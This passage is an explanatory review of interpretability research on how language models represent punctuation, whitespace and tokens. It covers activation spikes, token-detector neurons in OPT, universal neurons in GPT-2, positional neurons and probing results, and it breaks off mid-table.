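Experiments on trained models show that depending on the spike is different from needing it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, in which the first token consistently has the spike. In the layers after the spike appears, they zeroed part of that token's input to attention, starting with the coordinates with the largest normalisation scales.

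- Zeroing 10% of the coordinates in a fine-tuned model raised its average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9.
- Zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9.
- When the model was fine-tuned with all of them already at zero, it scored 62.2.

Shi and colleagues conclude that weakening a sink helps but removing it hurts. The improvement is small, though, and the last result suggests that even after its original training, the model can learn to work mostly without this input.

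### Spikes in recent models

Massive activations are still common. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models from eight families on about 19.5 million tokens of text. Twenty had at least one value above 100 that was also more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. The largest value was 696,320, in Gemma 3 27B. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models did not meet the criterion, and the largest value in one of them was 132.

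Model size alone doesn't explain such differences. Activations usually grow with model size within a family, but Qwen3 32B reaches 35,328, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses only some of its parameters for each token reaches 1,512. The survey compares finished models that differ in many ways, so we can't tell from it which difference matters.

Gated attention may partly explain Qwen3.5's low values. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid model. Most of its layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary and uses less compute than full attention. Every fourth layer uses full attention, with a gate on its output. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the spikes in hybrid models peak just before the full-attention layers. In small models they trained, moving the full-attention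 layer moved the peak with it. Adding an output gate made the peak much smaller but didn't remove it. Qwen3.5 also has weak peaks.

This is good evidence that the spikes play some role in full attention. Trained hybrids also depend on them. Deleting the four largest coordinates before each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to the unchanged model.

The clearest examples of spikes at full stops and line breaks come from models released in 2023, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In the examples from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B, the spikes are at the first token or the BOS token. A newer model can therefore have enormous activations in a few fixed coordinates without a spike at any full stop, so these spikes don't reliably mark punctuation.

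## Are there feed-forward neurons that detect particular tokens?

Large models have thousands of feed-forward neurons that each respond to one word and almost nothing else. It is less clear whether any neurons respond this way to line breaks or commas. Most studies of token detectors didn't test this, and one of the largest excluded line breaks from its data.

### Quotation marks and line lengths in recurrent networks

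The search for such units is older than today's language models. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict *War and Peace* and the source code of Linux one character at a time. The networks they looked inside were LSTMs, which read a text in order and carry a set of numbers called cells from each character to the next. At each character, the value c of a cell changes to

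c ← f·c + i·g

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and g is new content between −1 and 1. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the cell keeps its value. It can therefore store a fact about the text for a long time.

Several cells had a clear pattern:

- One started each line with a high value, which fell with every character until the next line break.
- One was active inside quotation marks, in one case for about 230 characters, although training had covered dependencies of at most 100.
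- In the Linux model, others were active inside comments and strings or in the condition of an "if" statement, and one became more active as the indentation got deeper.

All of these cells depend on punctuation or whitespace, but none of them detects a particular character. The quotation cell is active on ordinary letters, but only inside a quotation. If the opening and closing marks are the same character, the cell has to switch on at one and off at the other, so its value must differ between them. The line-length cell probably helps predict the next line break. In *War and Peace*, line breaks come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than a model that used only the last 20 characters. Karpathy and colleagues did not disable the cell to see whether the predictions got worse.

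Such cells were also uncommon. In a blog post on the same work, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable function. One cell, in a model trained on Wikipedia, was active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but it switched on only after the second bracket, so a unit that appears to respond to a bracket can also depend on the character before it.

### Token detectors in OPT

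The best evidence for neurons that detect particular tokens comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero, and there is no need to choose a threshold. Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of prose, forum posts, mathematics and code, and looked for detectors in the first half of each model:

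1. For each neuron, they counted how many different tokens it takes to account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings. They kept the neuron if the answer was five or fewer.
2. They listed the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. They called the neuron a token detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

A detector has a recall of at least 95% on each of its tokens and a precision of at least 95% on the group. The test excludes the special token at the start of each text, because many neurons fire mostly on it.

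This standard is hard to meet for rare words. If "weather" appears 500 times in 5 million tokens, a detector for it can fire on only about 25 other tokens, or one in 200,000, compared with one in a thousand for the line-break neuron in the earlier example.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which is only about 0.2% of its neurons, since each of its layers has as many neurons as all of GPT-2 small. Each detector usually responds to several forms of one word.

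| Layer | Tokens that the neuron detects | Tokens that it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "title", "Title", "titles" | "holder", "holders" |
| 5 | "weather", "Weather" | "patterns", "conditions" |
| 10 | "school", "School", "schools", "schooling", "chool" | "girl", "boy", "district" |

In all three examples, the neuron detects at least one form of the word both with and without a leading space. These neurons treat the two versions alike, which is the opposite of marking whitespace. (A detector can have more than five tokens, as the "school" neuron does, because the limit in the first step leaves out forms that are too rare to matter.)

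Larger models have more detectors. In models below 13 billion parameters, the number per layer rises with depth and then falls, while larger models have many detectors from the first layer. Each layer of the 66-billion-parameter model covers at most about 1,500 tokens, but all its layers together cover more than 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary. The total is this high because each layer's detectors mostly respond to tokens that earlier layers don't cover.

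Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mainly with simple patterns, such as which word is present, and that a large model has enough neurons for some of these patterns to have their own. This also fits the finding that, in some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on an even larger sample of 20 million tokens. Some of these neurons may detect tokens or phrases too rare to appear in the sample.

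### Could a line-break neuron pass this test?

Voita and colleagues don't report how many detectors respond to whitespace or punctuation, and all their examples are words. Their test could identify a neuron for commas or for line breaks, since OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, in which a few tokens account for nearly all line breaks. A neuron that fired on every token with a leading space would fail the test at the first step, because thousands of different tokens trigger it. A neuron for punctuation in general would probably fail for the same reason.

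A neuron could also pass while detecting only some members of a class. For example, a neuron that always fires on the token for one line break but never on the token for two in a row would be an excellent detector of the first token but have lower recall on the class.

The OPT models are public, so searching the list of detected tokens for line breaks, commas and full stops would be fairly easy. If the list contained one of these, the neuron that detects it would come close to being a signature channel. We would still need to check that the neuron works equally well in prose and in code, because the 95% figures are averages over all the data.

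Other neurons respond to sequences of tokens. Voita and colleagues looked for neurons that detect particular three-token sequences, allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron, and again found more in larger models. For example, a neuron might fire on a full stop only after "e" and "g". It would fire only on full stops, but its recall on them would be tiny.

Token detectors also seem to depend on a model's design. The OPT model with 350 million parameters has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialise in a few tokens as the other models' neurons do. This model applies normalisation after each layer instead of before, which Voita and colleagues think explains the difference.

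The test is hard to apply to most newer models because their gated neurons are rarely exactly zero, and the small values may matter. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) studied a few neurons in each layer of such models that react very differently to similar inputs. These neurons separate words such as determiners and prepositions by how far the weighted sum at the gate falls below zero, most strongly in early layers. Removing only these differences made the models noticeably worse at grammar. We would miss these differences if we counted a neuron as off whenever its gate was negative.

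### Removing the token that triggered the neuron

Although a token's embedding already identifies it, a model may also use a neuron to detect the token in order to remove that information. OPT, like GPT-2, uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the vector at "school" initially favours "school" as the next token, and this has to change before the output.

In an example with two coordinates, the output weights are (1, 0) for "school" and (0, 1) for "district", and the residual stream at the token "school" is (3, 1). How a neuron with an activation of 2 changes the residual stream depends on its output weights v.

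| | Residual stream | Score of "school" | Score of "district" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the neuron | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| v = (0, 0.8), promotes "district" | (3, 2.6) | 3 | 2.6 |
| v = (−1, 0.8), also removes "school" | (1, 2.6) | 1 | 2.6 |

With the first neuron, "school" is still ahead. The model would have to add 3.6 to the second coordinate to give "district" a lead of 1.6 by addition alone. That would lengthen the vector from 3.2 to 5.5, and normalisation would shrink everything else in it. The second neuron gives "district" the same lead with a vector of length 2.8.

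Voita and colleagues multiplied each detector's output weights by the output matrix and looked at the lowest scores as well as the highest. They found that more than 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half expected if the output weights were unrelated to those tokens. The "school" neuron, for instance, raises the score of "district" by 0.09 per unit of activation and lowers that of "School" by 0.15. Researchers had mostly assumed that the current token gradually disappears as the layers add information about the next one.

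This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but it has two possible explanations. The neurons may remove information that the model no longer needs, or they may predict that "school" rarely follows "school". Both would produce the same weights when the input and output embeddings share a table. Voita and colleagues did not disable the neurons to see whether later layers could still identify the token. In Llama models, Feucht and colleagues' probes could still identify ordinary single-token words in the early layers, so detectors may not remove much information about them.

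The predictive explanation would also make whitespace a special case. In indented code, one single-space token often follows another, so a neuron that responded to a space by lowering the score of the same token would often make the prediction worse. Nobody seems to have checked whether whitespace detectors, if any exist, remove their own token.

A neuron's effect on what it detects also varies with depth. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared each neuron's input weights with its output weights in 12 newer models. A neuron strengthens what it detects if the two point the same way and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. The median neuron strengthens its input in the early layers and weakens it in the last ones. OPT's token detectors, by contrast, remove their triggers in the first half of the model. But a group as small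 as 0.2% of neurons has little effect on the median, so both findings could hold in the same model.

### Neurons that recur when a model is trained again

A chance match would be unlikely to recur in a retrained model, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses this to pick out neurons worth studying. The experiments covered five retrained copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, each from a different random start. (The copies are not OpenAI's originals, so neuron 584 in one of them has no connection to the one with five labels.)

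For each neuron in one copy, the researchers calculated how strongly its activations over 100 million tokens correlate with those of every neuron in another copy, and kept the best match. Some correlation is inevitable with so many candidates. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copy, and subtracted:

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match − best match after mixing)

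A neuron whose best match is 0.8 in every copy, but 0.2 after mixing, has an excess of 0.6. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a cut-off they describe as somewhat arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) were universal, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

They then ran several hundred automatic tests on these neurons. Each test takes a label, such as "contains a digit", and measures how much knowing whether the label applies reduces the variance in a neuron's activation. For the line-break neuron in the earlier worked example, the reduction would be 62%. The universal neurons fell into a few families.

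| Family | When it fires | Main location in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | on one particular word or word piece | first two layers |
| Alphabet | on one letter, and less strongly on tokens that start with it | not stated |
| Previous token | on the token after a particular token | layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | on plurals, negation, certain verb forms and so on | no particular depth |
| Semantic | in text on a topic or in a language | not stated |

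The researchers also found neurons that respond to a token's position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to the surrounding text rather than to single tokens.

Unigram neurons were the most common type, and several neurons often respond to the same word. Some neurons for "on", for example, differ in whether they fire when it is a separate word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one. The researchers think that a token's embedding doesn't hold all the information the model needs about the token, and that these neurons add to it. If so, that weakens the argument that a model gains little from recomputing a token's properties.

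Alphabet neurons are the clearest example of neurons responding to a class of tokens defined by spelling. Eighteen of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron of this kind.

The most relevant neuron for punctuation belongs to the previous-token family. It fires approximately if and only if the *previous* token contains a comma, either alone or merged with another mark. The neuron is therefore active on the token after the comma and should be silent on the comma itself. Information about the comma must reach it through attention. A test that paired activations with the current token would miss this neuron.

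The study could not have found universal neurons that fire only on line breaks, even if all five copies of the model had them, because the researchers left all line-break tokens out of the correlations. The correlations did include commas, full stops and spaces, but the paper does not single out a universal neuron that fires on commas themselves. It also gives no precision or recall for any neuron.

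### Neurons that affect spaces and brackets in the output

The same researchers also found a universal neuron that raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space, as a class, and lowers the scores of those that don't. They identified it by multiplying neurons' output weights by the output matrix, which doesn't show when the neuron fires. It could be active on any token that might be followed by either a new word or more of the current one.

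Another neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Neurons that suppress a set of tokens tend to fire more often when the next token does belong to that set, probably because they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. Someone who looked only at this neuron's activations could therefore wrongly conclude that it makes opening brackets more likely.

Neurons that promote a set of tokens become more common after the middle of the model, while neurons that suppress a set are concentrated at the very end. So in the last layers of GPT-2, a neuron that is active near a space or bracket is at least as likely to relate to the next token as to the current one.

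### When universal neurons appear and what removing them costs

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through, to 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. These shares depend a lot on the cut-off for excess correlation. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, but only 2.4% passed one of 0.6.

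Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing the others had little effect. Removing the universal neurons in the first layer did far more damage than removing those in any other layer. The unigram neurons are mostly in the first two layers of GPT-2 Medium, so this result suggests that the model relies on them.

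The comparison with non-universal neurons is harder to believe. The paper describes removing all of them, which would be about 94% of the model's neurons, with minimal change in the output. That would be remarkable, so the experiment needs to be repeated with equal numbers of neurons in each group. Nandan and colleagues didn't sort the neurons by the tokens they respond to, so we can't tell how much of the damage involves whitespace or punctuation.

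### Neurons that join pieces of words

Some early neurons respond to a word that the tokenizer has split. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found neurons of this kind in models with a modified nonlinearity called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. If three neurons have inputs of 4, 1 and 0, their outputs are about 3.74, 0.05 and 0. If all three inputs are 2, each output is only about 0.67. This favours representing something with one strongly active neuron instead of several moderately active ones. In randomised, blinded tests, Anthropic found that people could understand a substantially larger share of the neurons in these models, and the models lost little or no performance.

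A neuron that joins word pieces detects a word rather than a single token, because it fires on the last piece only if the right pieces come before it. If the tokenizer splits "straggler" into "st", "rag" and "gler", a "straggler" neuron should fire on "gler" in that word but not in another. The blinded tests measured whether a neuron had an understandable description and did not specifically measure responses to whitespace or punctuation.

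These results give some reason to expect neurons for *combinations* of punctuation marks. A tokenizer creates the same problem when it splits an ellipsis into three full stops as when it splits a word. A neuron that responded to the complete ellipsis would look like a full-stop neuron in a small sample, but it would respond to almost no full stops at the ends of sentences.

### Token detectors in Mamba

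Models without attention may also have token detectors. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for units that respond to particular tokens in Mamba, a family of state-space models. These models read a text in order and update a summary of fixed size, somewhat like an LSTM. The researchers call their units activation subspaces and derive them from weighted sums of the model's hidden states, rather than using single neurons.

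Mohan and colleagues found the most token-detecting subspaces in the early layers. In the larger models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters), more of them appeared in the middle layers. GPT-2, which they used for comparison, had a low and fairly stable number across layers. The early peak resembles the pattern in OPT, although OPT's largest models have many detectors from the first layer.

Their definition is looser than the one for OPT, however, because a subspace counts if it is consistently high on a particular token, even if it is also high on others. A subspace that is high on both commas and "the" could therefore count as a detector for each, even if its response depends on token frequency. Mohan and colleagues mention punctuation as an example of what a subspace might detect, but they don't count it separately or say whether any subspace responds to punctuation marks as a class.

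## How do context, position and depth change the signal at a token?

In GPT-2 small, a full stop at position 6 starts with a different vector from one at position 600. From the first attention layer on, the vector also depends on the earlier tokens, and later layers change it further. OPT's token detectors still fire on their words at least 95% of the time, but many other channels are less stable.

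### Neurons that respond to position

Some feed-forward neurons respond to a token's position and hardly at all to the text. Voita and colleagues noticed neurons in OPT that fired only at the first few positions, whatever the input was. They then ran the models on full-length inputs of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and calculated how much a token's position reveals about whether each neuron fires:

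I = average over positions p of [ fₚ · log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) · log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

fₚ is how often the neuron fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. I is 0 if the neuron fires equally often at every position, and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if it fires on every token in the first half of the text and on none in the second half. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if I was above 0.05.

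The neurons that depend most clearly on position are either on or off at a given position. Some fire at every position up to a certain point and never after it, or the other way round. Others, called oscillatory neurons, switch on and off repeatedly as the text goes on. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters), ten strongly oscillatory neurons together cover all positions, and none is redundant. Any token within a neuron's range makes it fire, whether or not it is a full stop.

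Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, while larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons that go from always firing to never firing are also replaced by neurons that reach only one of these extremes. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on absolute position. When the team trained its own 125-million-parameter models, oscillatory neurons appeared only in the longest of three runs, so training length matters too.

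Many newer models don't add a position vector to the residual stream, but they could still have positional neurons. Voita and colleagues trained one small model without position encoding, and it developed neurons that fire only before or after a certain position, though no oscillatory ones.

A positional neuron is easy to mistake for a full-stop neuron. In a test set of sentences like "The spy helped the poet.", the full stop is always the sixth token, provided each word is one token. A neuron that fires from position 6 onwards would therefore separate full stops from the other tokens perfectly. Testing it on a single longer text would reveal the mistake, because it would also fire on later tokens that aren't full stops.

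A full-stop neuron can depend on position even if it doesn't count as positional, because a neuron that rarely fires can't score highly on I. Suppose 4% of tokens are full stops, and a neuron fires on all of them in the first half of a text but on none in the second half. Its I is only 0.014, far below the cut-off. To detect this dependence, we would have to measure the neuron's recall separately at early and late positions.

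### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

A neuron in the very first layer can respond to words hundreds of tokens back. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* shows how to find such neurons in GPT-2 small from its weights and one sample text, without recording activations on a large collection:

1. Split each attention head's weight on an earlier token into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on which token it is. The weight is the product of the two, divided by the sum of these products over all positions.
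2. Pick out heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on the tokens' identities. Six of the first layer's heads meet this description. For these heads, the sum covers so many tokens that it is similar from one text to the next.
3. Take the value of the sum from the sample text and treat it as a constant.
4. Each earlier token now adds an amount to a neuron's input that depends only on its position and its vocabulary entry. The entries that add or subtract the most show which contexts the neuron responds to.

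Neuron 704 fires on text in British and other Commonwealth English. The tokens that add the most to its activation include "UK", "favour", "centre" and "BBC", while those that subtract the most include "color", "favor" and "Texas". Other neurons found in this way respond to code, astronomy or religious text.

The approximation is good enough to identify what a neuron responds to. On 1,000 web texts, the estimated contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. The estimates are less accurate for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of very common words.

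The analysis holds the current token fixed at "the", so it measures what the context adds to a neuron's input but not what a full stop would add. Both can matter for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is 2 higher on a full stop than on "the", and 3 higher in code than in prose:

| Neuron's input | Prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| "the" | −2.5 | 0.5 |

In code, this neuron is far more active on full stops than on "the", but in prose it is barely active on either. If it were tested only on Python, it would look like a full-stop neuron, and a test only on novels would miss it. Because it rarely fires on other tokens, its precision might be high in both cases, so the error would show up only in its recall on prose.

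### Does the token's identity fade with depth?

A channel that identifies full stops in layer 2 may not do so in layer 10, because the layers gradually turn a description of the current token into a prediction of the next one. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) measured this change in models with the same architecture, trained on the same text for three different tasks. At each layer, the researchers grouped millions of vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters, then calculated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its token.

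- In the model that predicted the next word, this information declined steadily from layer to layer.
- In the model that filled in masked words, as BERT does, it declined and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to name the token at that position.
- In the translation model, it declined much less.

The fading therefore depends on what the model has to predict. Information about position also faded, more in the next-word and masked-word models than in the translation model. In the next-word and translation models, the vectors of frequent tokens changed more between layers than those of rare tokens, although this difference mostly disappeared towards the top of the next-word model. Full stops are very frequent, so their vectors probably change more than most in the lower layers of a next-word model.

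Feucht and colleagues used probes to show that Llama models lose information about token identity much more sharply at the last token of a name or split word than elsewhere. At the end of "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer identify "Star" or "Wars". In their summary, they place this drop around layer 10 of 32. The drop may well not occur at a full stop after an ordinary word.

The identities of individual tokens may fade in runs of punctuation. Feucht and colleagues scored sequences of tokens by how much their identities faded between layers 1 and 9. In Llama 2 7B, one of the ten highest-scoring sequences was a line of 72 equals signs, which the tokenizer splits into eight tokens. The line occurred only twice in the sample, so this is weak evidence. But if the model does treat such a line as one unit, a channel that reliably marks a single equals sign could fail at the end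 of the line.

Li and Subramani extended this work to 25 models by testing whether probes could identify the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked". The accuracy of a linear probe usually fell with depth:

| Model | Start | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
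| Goldfish English | 92.6% | 85.9% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |

In Gemma, some of the loss reverses in the later layers. Depth doesn't weaken every kind of information about a word. Grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, could be identified with over 93% accuracy at all five depths in these four models.

Li and Subramani also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 64 hidden units. It identified words slightly more accurately than the linear probe at most depths, which suggests that the vectors hold some information that a weighted sum can't recover. But a more flexible probe can also memorise more, so they tested for this by giving every word form a random label and training both probes to predict these labels. The nonlinear probe's advantage was usually larger on the random labels than on the real ones, so they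 attribute part of its advantage on the real labels to memorisation.

This objection is weaker if we only want to know whether the token can be identified from the vector. A probe can predict the random label for "walked" on new examples only if the vector still contains information that identifies "walked". Success on random labels is therefore evidence of that information, even if the probe has learned nothing about how "walked" relates to "walk".

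These probes covered only words made of letters and apostrophes. Full stops could be easier to identify, since they come in few kinds and are very common. But as with linear probes, we would learn little about single channels even from perfect accuracy.

Lower probe accuracy also doesn't mean that the information is gone. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that models with smooth nonlinearities such as GELU almost surely give different texts different last-token vectors. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and never found two texts with the same vector. But their algorithm for recovering the exact text needs the vectors at every position in a layer, not just the last one. The proof sets no minimum size for the differences between vectors, so some could be too small for the model to use.

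### What the vector at a full stop holds about its sentence

By the same proof, the vector at a full stop differs for every text that could precede it. In practice, the differences are large enough to reconstruct short sentences. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) took the vector at the final full stop from five layers of seven language models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate network to write out the preceding text from that one vector, and counted only exact matches as correct.

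| Text before the full stop | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet" | 100% at every layer tested |
| Lists of three to five nouns | typically above 85% |
| Sentences with varied grammar, often with two clauses | typically above 50% |

The simple sentences all follow one pattern, with 80 possible nouns and 16 possible verbs, so the network had to recover only three words and their order, out of about 100,000 combinations. Even so, it could do this from the first layer's output, where the vector at a full stop already differs between "the spy helped the poet" and "the poet helped the spy".

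Punctuation seems to hold more information about the preceding text than most tokens do. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined a token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, the reconstruction error on Wikipedia passages was lowest for punctuation and for determiners such as "the", and highest for nouns. Part of this gap could arise because the kinds of token follow different text, and text that ends just before a full stop may be easier to reconstruct.

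Information about the earlier text also peaks in later layers than information about the token itself. *Rep2Text* (2025) reconstructed 16-token passages from the vector at their last token in Llama 3.1 8B, and recovered the most from layers 10 to 15. The best layer varied between models. These last tokens were not chosen to be punctuation, but if full stops behave similarly, the earlier text is easiest to recover from their vectors well after the first few layers, where words are usually easiest to identify.

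### Does the model use this information?

Even though a separate network can recover a sentence from the signal at its full stop, the language model may not do so. To test whether punctuation affects performance, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted all of it from two benchmarks. The accuracy of four models fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On BABILong, where the model has to find facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points. Deleting common words such as "the" and "and" usually did more damage. But text without punctuation is ambiguous and unlike most training data, so we would expect some loss of accuracy even if the models stored nothing at punctuation marks.

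Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, left the text alone and changed the vectors. They trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" After a chosen layer, they set some of the vectors to zero:

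- If zeroing the vectors at full stops and question marks makes the model fail, punctuation is *necessary* at that layer.
- If the model still succeeds when every other vector is zero, punctuation is *sufficient*.

In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, it was both in only the first of 24 layers. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not both necessary and sufficient in any layer.

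The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks because it depends mostly on the question mark. In the last five layers, keeping only the question mark was enough, and zeroing it alone was very damaging. But the question mark also ends the example puzzles, and a model of this kind normally produces its answer from the vector at the last token. A word there might have given the same result, so the experiment should be repeated with prompts that don't end in punctuation. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

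The sufficiency test zeroes every token except punctuation, including the first token, which removes the spike that many models depend on. DeepSeek or Gemma could therefore fail the test even if the punctuation held everything needed for the answer.

A second experiment is better evidence that the full stops themselves matter. Chauhan and colleagues ran a model on a puzzle that began "Dave is nice." and replaced the vector at the first full stop with the one from "Ben is purple." They asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the sentence the new vector came from was just above 20% in the early layers, rose to around 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, but the swap had little effect in Gemma.

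Replacing the vectors at the words of the first sentence, but not at its full stop, had a large effect in the early layers of all three models. The effect then dropped sharply. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the drop coincided with the peak in the effect of replacing the vector at the full stop. These two models therefore seem to move information from the words to the full stop in the first few layers, then use it from there in later layers.

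It is unclear why Gemma is different. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the length of text a model can process may matter, or that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model. The first explanation doesn't fit their figures, since they list a limit of 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. They also retrained all of GPT-2's weights but used a lighter method for the other two models, which could explain some of the differences.

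### Information at a full stop and a channel for full stops

A model can store information about a sentence at its full stop without having a channel that encodes "full stop". As McCoy and colleagues point out, the full stop is the first position at which the whole sentence is available, since attention can't use later tokens, so it is a convenient place for a summary. A channel that contributes to the summary could be high after "The spy helped the poet." and low after "The poet helped the spy.", although the current token is a full stop in both cases.

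Other channels might respond to the end of a sentence, whatever marks it. Such a channel would be high on most full stops in ordinary prose. It should also be high on question marks and low on the decimal point in "3.14", which GPT-2's tokenizer turns into the same token as a full stop. A signature channel for full stops would be low on question marks and high on that decimal point.

We can isolate the effect of the current token by comparing "The spy helped the poet." with the same words followed by a comma. The position and all the earlier tokens are identical, so any difference in a channel must come from the last token. Repeating the comparison with many sentences, at many positions, would show how stable that difference is.

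Stability matters because the stored context also makes full stops harder to detect. Suppose a channel averages 5 on full stops and 0 on other tokens, and we count it as firing above 2.5. Full stops are 4% of tokens, and context makes the channel's values normally distributed around each average.

| Standard deviation due to context | Recall | Firing rate on other tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
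| 1 | 99% | 0.6% | 87% |
| 2 | 89% | 11% | 26% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 14% |

A chart of the channel's average value for each token would look the same in all three cases, with full stops clearly highest. But in the last case, about six in seven firings would be on other tokens.

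## How are spaces, line breaks and punctuation represented across many channels?

A weighted combination of coordinates can identify a token class even when no single coordinate does. In GPT-2 small's embedding table, before any layer has run, such combinations already separate tokens that start with a space from those that don't.

### Two clusters in GPT-2's embeddings

A method called singular value decomposition finds the directions along which GPT-2's embedding vectors extend furthest:

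1. Take any direction of length 1 and calculate each token's projection on it, which is a weighted sum of the token's 768 numbers. Choose the direction for which the squared projections have the largest total.
2. Among the directions perpendicular to that one, choose the one with the largest total.
3. Continue in the same way until there are 768 directions.

The first direction may be a frequency signal, like coordinate 138. If we plot every token by its projections on the second and third directions, the tokens that begin with a space form one cluster and the rest form a separate one.

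The method uses only the numbers in the embedding table, not the tokens' spelling, so the leading space must be one of the largest differences between GPT-2's embeddings. One likely reason is that GPT-2 uses the same table for output, and at almost every step it has to predict whether the next token starts a new word or continues the current one.

The two versions of a word, such as "the" with and without a leading space, still have similar embeddings, but the vector for the version with the space tends to be shorter. If we skip all 12 layers and multiply an embedding directly by the output matrix, the highest-scoring token is almost always the original one. For some tokens with a leading space, however, the same word without the space scores higher because its vector is longer. For example, if the vectors with and without the space have lengths 3 and 4 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the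 first has a score of 3 × 3 = 9 with itself and 3 × 4 × 0.95 = 11.4 with the second.

The plot doesn't rule out a single coordinate that separates the two groups nearly as well. Checking all 768 coordinates would be easy, since it requires only the embedding table. But a direction that combines several coordinates can separate the groups even if no single coordinate does.

### When only a combination works

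Here are six made-up tokens with two coordinates, x and y. A dot stands for a leading space.

| Token | x | y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ·of | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ·cat | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| ·run | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| ing | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| cat | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| run | 7 | 9 | −2 |

A cut-off on x or y alone classifies at most four of the six tokens correctly, but a cut-off on x − y classifies all six. Both coordinates also vary with the word itself, and the subtraction cancels that variation.

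With more coordinates, a token class can be detectable even if its effect on each one is tiny. Suppose the class raises every coordinate by 0.2 standard deviations, and the coordinates otherwise vary independently. If we add up n of them, the difference between the class and other tokens grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n.

| Coordinates added up | Gap between the classes, in standard deviations | Tokens of each kind classified correctly |
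|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 54% |
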